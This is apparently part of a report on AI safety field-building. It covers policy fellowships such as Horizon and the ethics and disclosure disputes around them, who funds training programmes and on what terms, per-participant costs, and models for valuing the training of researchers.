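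Horizon fellows train remotely and part-time from January to March 2027 while keeping their current jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most receive several offers. Those who match usually start in the summer.

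Horizon pays the salary, while the host supervises and directs the work. Junior fellows serve six months on a base salary of $78,000 a year and can work only at think tanks. Fellows with at least three years' relevant experience or a PhD serve 12 months on $130,000 and can also work in Congress or at a federal agency. A new senior level, for people with 12 or more years of experience, pays at least $190,000. Fellows at the two higher levels may be able to renew for a second term. All fellows also get $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development.

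These salaries have risen since 2023, when most fellows received $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot warned then against paying so much that the programme attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. He wanted pay that wouldn't deter a good engineer but would still favour people who planned to stay.

The announcement also points people with policy experience to Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which aims to place them in executive-branch offices as soon as possible. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) describes one-year, full-time posts on subjects such as AI security and cybersecurity.

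When a placement ends, the fellow may stay at the host, move elsewhere in government or go back to the private sector. Horizon offers career advice, but a host that wants to keep a fellow must find the money and a vacancy.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs much the same kind of programme for journalists. It teaches them about AI, pays them a stipend and places them in newsrooms, where editors direct their reporting. Their work is easier to judge than a congressional aide's because it is published under their names. But Tarbell faces a similar question about whether funders influence what the public reads.

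### Ethics and disclosure rules

American law lets private non-profits pay people who work inside the government. For federal agencies, the usual basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. In Congress, the House and Senate have different ethics rules.

The Senate bans private subsidies for its official work but makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the supervising senator decides whether a programme qualifies, and fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of whoever funds them. Fellows who work full-time for more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

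Rule 41 of the United States Senate requires supervisors to report anyone who works there for more than four weeks while paid by an outside source. Supervisors must report the source and amount of pay when the person starts, at the end of each quarter and when the person leaves. Fellows paid above a threshold, which was $150,160 in 2025, must also disclose their own finances. Horizon's new senior fellows would probably exceed that threshold if they went to the Senate.

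The House relies on broader principles. Its Ethics Committee says outside organisations may sponsor fellows if this gives no "undue advantage to special interests". The committee also advises that a body unconnected to the congressional office should run the programme and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing.

Offices have often neglected even the Senate's paperwork on fellows. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, examined 2,014 Senate forms going back to 1988. Around 16% of the reports on fellows' pay left out who was paying, and 17% left out how much. *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, by POGO's Tim Stretton, also describes a programme with 87 alumni, almost half of whom had served in the Senate. POGO found no forms for 76% of those who had served there. The House kept no records of its fellows, so nobody could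 run the same check on them.

Stretton also found that the forms didn't always show the original source of the money. One fellow named a scientific association as the payer, although an engineers' industry group had provided the salary. Stretton thought fellowships were useful to understaffed offices and didn't want Congress to abolish them. He asked the House to adopt the Senate's disclosure rules, both chambers to enforce them, and Congress to put the forms online.

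### The dispute over Horizon

In October 2023 Politico made Horizon the best-known example of this problem. Its article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) repeated Politico's findings about where they worked. Each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, one Democrat and two Republicans, had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI and whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

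Critics objected to the fellows' access and feared that the network would turn Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from rules on present harms. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, also argued that licensing would favour the few companies able to afford it, some of them with ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon. According to The New American, he said Horizon's founders first ran the fellowship as consultants, until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows directly. Levine denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot described the relationship as "really hands-off". He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and hosts set the agenda, and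 would refuse money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He added that some people who had worked at big AI companies were highly critical of those companies.

If these replies are accurate, they answer the charge that a donor was giving orders to congressional staff. They don't fully answer the broader worry about donor influence, because a donor can affect policy just by paying for one kind of expert and not another. A senator's office with a free specialist in catastrophic AI risk and none in employment discrimination will probably hear more about catastrophic risk. But the senator chose to take that specialist and can ignore the advice.

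The Senate's conflict-of-interest rule doesn't settle the matter either, because its effect depends on what counts as an "interest". If a chipmaker pays a fellow's salary, the fellow clearly shouldn't work on chip exports. But a foundation may have nothing to sell and still care a great deal about how Congress regulates AI. If that concern counts, the rule could bar a Horizon fellow from the subject the office wanted help with, whereas a rule covering only financial interests would hardly restrict Horizon at all. Horizon also tells the government that it supplies scarce expertise, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a Senate fellowship mainly benefit the fellow.

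Two months after the first article, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to pay AI staff in Congress through a science non-profit. Those companies had a direct commercial interest in the outcome. Closing Horizon would therefore have left Congress dependent on other outside funders, possibly with greater conflicts of interest, unless Congress paid for more staff itself.

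The dispute has since focused more on export controls on advanced chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed to two fellows whose published profiles mentioned work on these controls, one at a House committee and one at the agency that enforces them. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for the best chips. Senators later added the bill to their version of the annual defence act. Banks's office didn't respond when asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.

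None of this proves that Horizon changed the law. Many national-security conservatives want export controls for their own reasons, and Banks may have hired someone who already agreed with him. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and cited essays in which some fellows rejected apocalyptic arguments about AI. Stretton still called the arrangement a conflict of interest and accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description fits company-funded fellows better than Horizon's, because Horizon's largest known backer is a philanthropist and the export controls restrict what chip companies can sell.

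Horizon has grown, raised its salaries and added a senior level. Disclosure is still an issue. In March 2026, AGI (2026), here a group that proposes reforms to Congress, asked for a study of how the House could better track its fellows.

### Why results are harder to judge than in research

A technical fellow often publishes a paper under their own name, which other researchers can read, cite or try to reproduce. A congressional fellow's best work may be to persuade a senator, in a private memo, to drop a bad clause. The public never sees the memo or the clause, because the office has good reasons to keep both confidential.

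Even when someone is publicly credited for their work on a policy, it is hard to tell what they contributed. Stretton describes a fellow from Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear-weapons lab, whom a leading senator thanked by name for work on a 2016 energy bill. The bill was long and many people had worked on it, so Stretton couldn't tell which parts the fellow had influenced, or whether any of those parts affected the lab.

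Placement programmes also have a reason not to count laws as successes. The more clearly a programme showed that its fellow had changed a bill, the more it would look like a lobbyist. Horizon says it has no policy goals, so reporting progress towards one would contradict that claim. People would also disagree about the value of such results, since a supporter of export controls and a chip company would judge the same amendment differently.

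Programmes therefore mostly report where their alumni go. GovAI says about 60% of its fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. In 2025 GovAI built its first full database of alumni careers, which it plans to use to improve its selection and career support.

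Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. This doesn't show that Horizon is more effective than GovAI, because the figure counts jobs in all areas of policy, not just AI governance, and Horizon's fellows have already spent six months to two years in such jobs. Horizon also selects people who are willing to live on a public salary, which explains some of the retention.

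The figure used to be higher. In a 2025 announcement on the job board Rise, Horizon reported that 100% of alumni had gone on to policy, public service or graduate study. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge also relied on a 100% rate in its case for donating, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, but didn't mention graduate study. The newer figure may be lower because it covers more alumni, uses a narrower definition, or both. A 100% rate was likely to fall once more than a few dozen people had finished the programme.

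Counts of people placed need similar care. Longterm Wiki's automatically generated page *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists 150 "fellows placed", but the sentence it quotes from Horizon's 2025 review refers to more than 150 people helped into technology policy across all of Horizon's programmes. Some of those people may only have attended a workshop or received career advice.

Demand from hosts is another sign that a programme is useful. Zwetsloot cited it as a reason to turn the original trial into a permanent organisation, and Horizon says nearly all its fellows find a host. An office that asks for a second fellow presumably found the first one helpful. But fellows arrive with their salaries paid, so an office might welcome someone it would not have hired itself. A job offer at the end of the fellowship is better evidence, because the host then has to give up something else to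 keep the person. Both fellows whose export-control work the Washington Examiner described received offers to continue in government.

A job offer shows that an employer valued the person, but not that policy improved. Zwetsloot expected many of the benefits to be "nebulous and long-term", such as having enough people in government who can answer a policymaker's questions about new technology. He also thought fellowships were too small to meet that need and wanted the government to build its own permanent expertise. If it did, Horizon would have fewer offices to fill, so a decline in its placements could be a sign of success.

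## Who pays, how much and on what terms

Trainees pay little or nothing for most of these programmes, so donors cover nearly all the cost. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient's capacity-building team has 11 people, a third of the staff who make its AI grants. According to Bergal, the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or about $14 million per member. She lists its biggest grantees as MATS, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Constellation, BlueDot Impact, LISA, Tarbell, 80,000 Hours, the events run by the research non-profit FAR.AI, and several university groups. Training people is not the main work of some of these grantees. The Centre for Effective Altruism, for example, runs conferences for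 people who want to do as much good as they can.

Some individual grants are public. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $25.6 million over three years for BlueDot in June 2025. The previous grant, in Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024*, was about $5 million over two years, so BlueDot's annual support from this funder more than tripled. Grantable, a directory of funders, lists $11.8 million from Good Ventures to Horizon in 2023. Open Philanthropy also made much smaller grants of $461,069 to Training for Good, partly for a fellowship in EU technology policy, and $140,382 to ML4Good for bootcamps.

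In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These totals combine technical research, security and field-building, and Oehlsen gave no separate 2026 figure for capacity-building. She wanted to act before very powerful AI arrives, and to help organisations grow in time to use money from new donors.

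Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what each major funder gives to AI safety as a whole:

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
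| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1.2 | 4 |

Coefficient's 2025 figure is higher here than in Oehlsen's post because Manifund added the totals of two funds that also pay for other work. Most of the 2026 figures are targets or projections.

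### Smaller funds and individual donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began as a way for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to give money on the advice of part-time evaluators. In its main 2026 round, SFF recommended $63 million for 114 organisations. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder that year and is paying $29 million of that total.

Individuals and new projects usually got funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made grants of $10,000 to $150,000. One grant supported Marius Hobbhahn's first safety research in 2022. The fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million. Several of the old fund's managers planned to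 keep making grants elsewhere, including through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that pools money from several donors.

In September 2026 Coefficient handed some of this work, a programme of grants for people changing careers, to BlueDot. By 1 November BlueDot had made 95 career-transition grants, averaging about $59,000, and 1,181 smaller ones averaging about $3,000. BlueDot also gives many people their first course in AI safety, and it now helps decide who can afford to leave a job to work in the field.

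Manifund lets anyone post a funding proposal in public. Individual donors can fund it, as can "regrantors", who spend a budget that donors have given them. In 2025 Manifund moved about $6 million to 144 projects, an average of roughly $41,000. Small donors matter most to organisations that larger funders have turned down, such as AI Safety Camp, which has appealed to the public for money to stay open.

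### Companies and governments

Frontier labs mainly pay for their own programmes. At its current rates, Anthropic spends about $67,000 on a fellow's pay over four months and another $60,000 on computing. Labs also support outside work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but its AI Safety Fund pays for research projects. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports one round of more than $5 million for 11 recipients. The fund now seems to be winding down. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million of grants to help society withstand risks from AI. By November it had not named the recipients, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any of the money would pay for training.

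Governments also prefer to fund research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools more than £27 million from public, corporate and charitable backers. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly offer universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Recipients may also use such grants to train doctoral students, but a bootcamp or student club without a laboratory's backing has little chance of getting one.

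### What Anthropic's stock market listing has changed so far

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 could eventually make far larger sums than these available. Before the listing, the company put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund. About half its employees take part in a donation scheme, in which Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one pledged. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match at about $144 billion in total, at the share price on 23 November. The seven founders have also promised 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they can change their minds.

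Little of this money is available yet. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November. Anthropic has set no timetable for its fund, and employees can leave donated shares in accounts that have no deadline for paying charities. No one has promised a specific portion of the money to AI safety. If training programmes received 1% of the employees' pledges and the match, that would be about $760 million, five times what Coefficient's capacity-building team gave in 2025.

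Some funders see a conflict of interest in money tied to AI companies. Astralis, which supports safety work in Europe and Asia, refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity so that it doesn't profit from the policy work it funds.

### How Coefficient decides on a grant

Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites proposals at any time from individuals and organisations for courses, fellowships, bootcamps, events, media and career advice. Coefficient promises most decisions within three months. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice to the university's researchers, puts the average grant at about $300,000. The larger fund that covers much of Coefficient's field-building made 43 grants in 2025, averaging about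 $2 million, so a few big grantees probably receive most of the money.

An investigator at Coefficient Giving discusses the plan with the applicant, including what the applicant would do with more or less money, and writes up the case for senior staff. Its *Grantmaking Process* estimates that a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Senior staff usually decide within another week or two. Since Coefficient simplified its rules in 2026, most grants need active approval from only one person besides the investigator. A partner such as Good Ventures then does legal checks and pays the grant. More than 99.5% of grants that reach this point go through.

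Luke Muehlhauser, who runs a grantmaking team at Coefficient, partly explains how investigators judge whether a programme is any good in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He writes that Coefficient's staff have watched the results of hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and can see private information about grantees and their effects. A former mentor or employer may well speak more frankly to a funder than in public. But outsiders can't check private references, and the people running a programme that Coefficient has misjudged may never learn why.

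Funders and grantees also know each other well. One person Bergal interviewed did the ERA and GovAI fellowships, then applied to work at Open Philanthropy. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* offers fellows a placement as junior grantmakers at Coefficient, though on a different team from the one that funds capacity-building. Coefficient Giving requires investigators to disclose conflicts of interest. Depending on how serious a conflict is, it may tell the people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or remove the investigator from the case.

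### Reporting and renewal

After making a grant, Coefficient requires no formal written reports by default, though the law requires them for some grants, including those to individuals. An investigator usually checks in every six months, by phone or with a short form, to ask about progress and problems. Before a renewable grant ends, Coefficient investigates again and looks mainly at what has happened since the previous investigation.

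Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* gives the fullest description of a grant renewal, though the rules of its AI teams may differ from those of its animal-welfare team. Grants normally last two years. To renew, grantees submit a budget, a list of achievements with evidence, and measurable goals. If the animal-welfare team declines to renew, it often pays for one more year at the same rate so that the organisation can adjust.

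Terms vary more in AI safety. BlueDot has three years of general support, which it can spend as it likes. MATS has received money for individual cohorts, including $2.3 million for research projects in winter 2024–25 (Good Ventures, *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*). ARENA received a grant in January 2025, only six months after its previous one. Short grants let a funder stop supporting a weak programme quickly. But a programme that renews every six months has to reapply before anyone can know what its latest participants went on to do, so the funder has to rely on early signs such as participants' satisfaction, finished projects and the reputation of the staff.

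### What funders publish about refusals

Coefficient publishes very little about the programmes it turns down. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* covers only approved grants, some of which never get a page. Oehlsen wrote, without giving a number, that Coefficient would keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets.

A few smaller funders do say how many applicants they accept. grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants in 2026, an acceptance rate of about 6%. A fund for research on corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it) chose eight of more than 100. Applicants don't always get a reply or feedback. Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals, and the Cooperative AI Foundation warned in *Research Grants 2025* that it couldn't give feedback to people rejected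 in the first stage.

SFF's managers were unusually open about its difficulties in 2026, admitting that some applications evaluators wanted to fund had not gone forward and that the process had caused confusion and delays. In October SFF publicly withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

Without a list of refusals, researchers can't compare funded programmes with similar ones that funders rejected.

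### What one participant costs

Grant records usually list one total without separating pay, housing and other costs. MATS, however, publishes two of the largest items for its 12-week programme starting in January 2027, a $19,200 stipend and a $24,000 computing allowance. The other three amounts below are assumptions chosen to show the rough scale.

| Cost | Per fellow | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $19,200 | Published rate |
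| Computing | $24,000 | Published allowance, if the fellow spends it all |
| Housing | $8,400 | Assumes $100 a night for 84 nights |
| Staff | $12,000 | Assumes one employee per five fellows, at $180,000 a year, with three cohorts a year |
| Office and meals | $4,500 | Assumes $75 a day for 60 working days |
| Total | $68,100 | |

Flights and any payments to mentors would add to this. A fellow working on theory might need hardly any computing, and without it the total falls to about $44,000. The extension can easily cost more than the programme itself, since six months of its stipend comes to $46,080.

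The grant for the winter 2024–25 cohort provides a partial check on the table. It gave $2.3 million for research projects, which would be about $29,000 each for 80 fellows or $19,000 each for 120. Neither figure looks out of line with the table, but the grant record doesn't show the number of fellows or who paid the rest of the cohort's costs.

ARENA costs less because it is shorter and pays no stipend. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* reproduces the record of an £845,790 grant. If that grant funded two or three courses of 27 people, the size of the latest one, the cost was between £10,000 and £16,000 per participant.

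A remote programme costs far less again. AI Safety Camp sought $230,000 to support 150 people, or about $1,500 each, so a place at MATS costs roughly 45 times as much. But MATS fellows work many more hours. If a camp participant works ten hours a week for three months, the camp costs about $12 per hour of work and MATS about $140.

Part of that gap arises because camp participants pay their own rent, often from another job, and volunteers lead the projects. The camp's donors don't pay for any of this, but participants and volunteers give up time they could have spent on something else. Cost per participant, unlike cost per new researcher, also doesn't account for whether the programme changed anyone's career.

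### Dependence on one funder

If Manifund's estimates are right, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money from major AI safety funders in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. The second figure depends on other funders carrying out their plans. It also understates Moskovitz's share, because besides funding Coefficient he pays for nearly half of SFF's main round and has contributed to Lightcone Commons. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub — Operating Costs* lists, among related grants, $16 million given in October 2024 towards the running costs of Longview, which advises other donors.

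A funder as large as Coefficient influences what programmes offer, even without giving instructions. Its call is for work on "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change civilisation at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A course about bias in today's hiring software would need another funder. Coefficient also encourages programmes on information security and the regulation of computing power, which it thinks others neglect. More recently, it has moved from answering applications towards choosing gaps itself and recruiting founders to fill them. Muehlhauser says it had to close one of its open calls to free up staff for this. This approach can produce useful programmes that nobody had proposed, but founders whose ideas don't fit Coefficient's strategy may have fewer places to apply.

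In a reply to Muehlhauser, a reader who had sometimes evaluated grants for SFF asked why good organisations still lacked money. He named five, including MATS and Tarbell, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He pointed out that SFF's part-time evaluators distribute millions after a month or two of work, and concluded that either the job was fairly easy or SFF was doing it badly.

Muehlhauser answered that some organisations want money from other sources because it is scarcer than Coefficient's. He said others could make good use of more money but don't meet Coefficient's standard, and some are waiting for its staff to investigate them. He thought SFF's evaluators might have decided differently with more time and information. This is a reasonable defence of careful grantmaking, but it means an organisation can go short of money for reasons unrelated to its quality. Coefficient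 says staff time is the main limit on its work.

Coefficient is trying to bring in more donors. Coefficient Giving says applicants to its AI governance call can let it share their proposals with more than 20 other philanthropists. That protects a grantee if Moskovitz and Tuna stop giving, but not if Coefficient's staff lose confidence in the grantee, since the other donors would be relying on the same advice. Grantees are better protected if their funders make separate judgements. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had raised more than $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and a Georgetown University think tank. Few training programmes have such a range of backers.

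### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field briefly had a second very large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund in February, planning to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. It made grants quickly and encouraged ambitious plans. It gave $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, which offered scholarships and a summer programme to talented teenagers.

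FTX ran out of money in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

FTX's collapse left grantees who were still waiting for their money with a budget shortfall, and some had already hired people or left jobs. Under American bankruptcy law, FTX's administrators could try to recover payments made before the collapse, so careful organisations that had already been paid hesitated to spend the money. Effective Ventures, the legal home of both 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, eventually agreed to return about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Some organisations were still dealing with missing grants or possible claims more than a year after the bankruptcy.

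FTX's collapse also affected programmes it had never funded, because former Future Fund grantees now applied to the same few remaining donors. Open Philanthropy invited applications from those affected, but paused most new commitments in this area while it reconsidered its standards. Its own resources had shrunk that year as Meta's share price fell.

Later withdrawals have been smaller and more orderly. In February 2026, just after applications closed for a round of grants, Coefficient Giving decided to close its fund for forecasting research. It told applicants in its *Request for Proposals* that it would still assess their proposals but fund fewer than planned. The Long-Term Future Fund set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects when it closed. FTX's grantees had no such transition. A final year of funding, which Coefficient's animal-welfare team often provides,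 gives an organisation time to find another donor or close properly, but only a funder that still has money can provide it.

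## Theoretical arguments and models of the value of training people

The usual reason for funding training instead of direct work, such as research or policy, is the multiplier argument. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal compares spending a small amount of time on direct work with spending it persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of the friend's life. If the friend agrees, the recruiter's lifetime impact grows by "almost a factor of 2". For example, someone with a 40-year career who spends one year recruiting such a friend is responsible for 79 years of work instead of 40.

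Bergal calls this the naive version because it depends on two premises. The friend's work must be at least as valuable as the work the recruiter gives up, and it must be feasible to persuade people who are as able as the recruiter. She supports the second premise with surveys and career histories. She says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work for the first premise, so she relies on her judgement. She thinks many recent hires at organisations such as Apollo Research and GovAI could start or help to lead a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good there. In 2021, when she divided her time between technical and capacity-building grants, she thought the capacity-building team had several times as much impact as the technical team, perhaps ten times. She now sees much better opportunities in technical grantmaking, so the gap has presumably narrowed.

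### Objections to the multiplier argument

The multiplier argument can't apply to everyone, because if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research. Bergal makes the narrower claim that the next few people choosing between recruiting and research should recruit. Whether she is right depends on how much training already exists. The rapid growth in fellowships could mean that the field has enough training or that it badly needs people to run the programmes.

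Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal he didn't know how many of those recent hires could found or lead such an organisation. He described MATS and Redwood as different ways to get more safety research done, and thought it very unclear which was better. But he considered MATS at least competitive, and said anyone who had advised against working on it in its early days had been badly wrong.

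Another objection is that recruits may be less able than their recruiter. But if the friend in the example is only half as productive, the recruiter's one year of effort still yields the equivalent of 20 years of work. It matters more whether the friend would have joined anyway, and what they give up by joining. A commenter on Bergal's post had met dozens of people who felt pushed towards AI whatever their experience, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding homeless people should switch. Another replied that the field also needs managers, recruiters and communications staff, and that many talented people stay away because they underestimate themselves. Both can be right, but the multiplier argument includes only the gain to AI safety, so a full account would subtract the loss to the recruit's old field.

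Research can also attract people to the field, and Bergal acknowledges that direct work may build capacity by showing that a subject contains important problems. Someone who changes career after reading a striking paper may never appear in a training programme's statistics. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees with Bergal that the field does too little capacity-building, but he sees research and capacity-building as complementary and wants researchers to spend more time helping newcomers. If he is right, a researcher who mentors for a few hours a week may get much of the multiplier without giving up research.

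### Arb Research's formula

The multiplier argument concerns one recruiter and one recruit. To assess what a programme does for a whole field, Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, adapted a simple model from the economics of growth. They wrote it for the consultancy Arb Research:

Field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Effort includes the hours people work. Productivity is the quality of what a researcher produces in a given time, and training can raise it. Allocation measures how well the field matches people to projects, from 0 to 1 (a perfect match). The model multiplies the four factors, so a 10% rise in any of them raises the field's output by 10%.

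Holton and Yagudin put most weight on the number of researchers because they think only that factor can grow without limit. A week has a fixed number of hours, a person can become only so productive, and allocation can't exceed 1. They cite the economist Chad Jones, who argues that rising education and better use of talent must eventually stop adding to growth, while a growing population can keep adding to it. They also thought AI Safety Camp was too short to have much lasting effect on the other three factors, which are hard to measure. They therefore judged the camp mainly by how many new researchers it produced.

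This reasoning works better over a century than over five years. Suppose allocation stands at 0.5 because half of all researchers are on projects that suit them badly. Raising it to 0.75 would increase output by 50%, as much as increasing the number of researchers by 50%. The upper limit of 1 would eventually matter, but a funder with a short horizon has no reason to consider it yet. The assumption that productivity has a maximum also looks weaker than it did in January 2024, because one researcher can now direct many AI agents.

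The formula can also mislead if adding people lowers one of the other factors. If a field takes on 20% more researchers but can't supervise them, and average productivity falls by a sixth, total output stays the same. MATS found signs of this in late 2025, when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Each senior researcher could supervise only a few juniors before quality suffered, so even organisations with money hired only people who needed little help. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but no permission to add staff. A new graduate who can't find a post has an allocation of zero in the formula.

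For this reason, MATS emphasises speeding up people's development more than converting them to AI safety. In a reply to Arb's assessment, it argued that training a researcher takes a long time and usually requires an apprenticeship with one of a small group of mentors. Without MATS, it said, many participants would move to a research hub on a small grant and hope a mentor answered their emails. By this argument, a programme can be valuable even if everyone it admits was already committed to the field.

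Grants can also run short. Holton and Yagudin compared paying an existing researcher about $80,000 for a year with spending about $40,000 to create a new one. If a university, company or government then employs the new researcher, the donor gets that person's later research for free. If the same donor has to keep paying, the new researcher competes with existing ones for money, and training more people will not advance a field that lacks funds. A commenter pointed out that a newcomer who wins a grant displaces only the weakest project that would otherwise have been funded. If a donor can afford 50 projects and the newcomer proposes the tenth best, the project previously ranked fiftieth loses its grant. A strong newcomer therefore adds a lot even when money is tight, but one near the cut-off adds almost nothing.

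### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published the field's most detailed attempt to quantify such considerations. To compare programmes as different as a summer course and a prize competition, it used a common unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

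The modellers calculated each participant's expected QARYs over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

"Role" expresses each job as an equivalent number of research scientists. The modellers counted a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. They did the calculation with and without the programme, multiplied the difference by the number of participants, and divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

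In their introductory example, an invented programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Because of the programme, those who become scientists work on adversarial robustness from the second year to the sixtieth, instead of on something irrelevant to safety. Each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the ten together are worth 11.6. Dividing by the cost of $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per $1 million.

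For real programmes, the modellers added one group of assumptions at a time. Their estimate for a scheme of undergraduate research stipends was 560 QARYs per $1 million when they considered only its cost and number of participants. It rose to 2,600 when they added the students' likely careers, and to 18,000 when they added ability and the relevance of the research. It then fell to 340, because the students would do most of their work years later, some would leave AI, and CAIS considered research next year to be worth 20% less than research today.

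| Programme | Intended for | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | Professionals | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | Professionals | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | Professionals | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | Students | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a talented scientist for one year | Comparison | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
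| Group at a leading university | Students | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a talented PhD student for five years | Comparison | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| ML Safety Scholars, a summer course | Students | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | Students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

Programmes for professionals came out ahead mainly because they cost little per person. The social event cost about $15 per attendee, and many attendees were professors, whom CAIS weighted heavily. CAIS assumed that attending would shift a person's research very slightly towards safety for many years. The estimate would have to be about 85 times too high before the event fell behind the undergraduate stipends. But nobody measured that shift, and an evening at a conference may well have no lasting effect. CAIS also warned that a social event is hard to expand, so it did not conclude that larger programmes were a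 waste of money.

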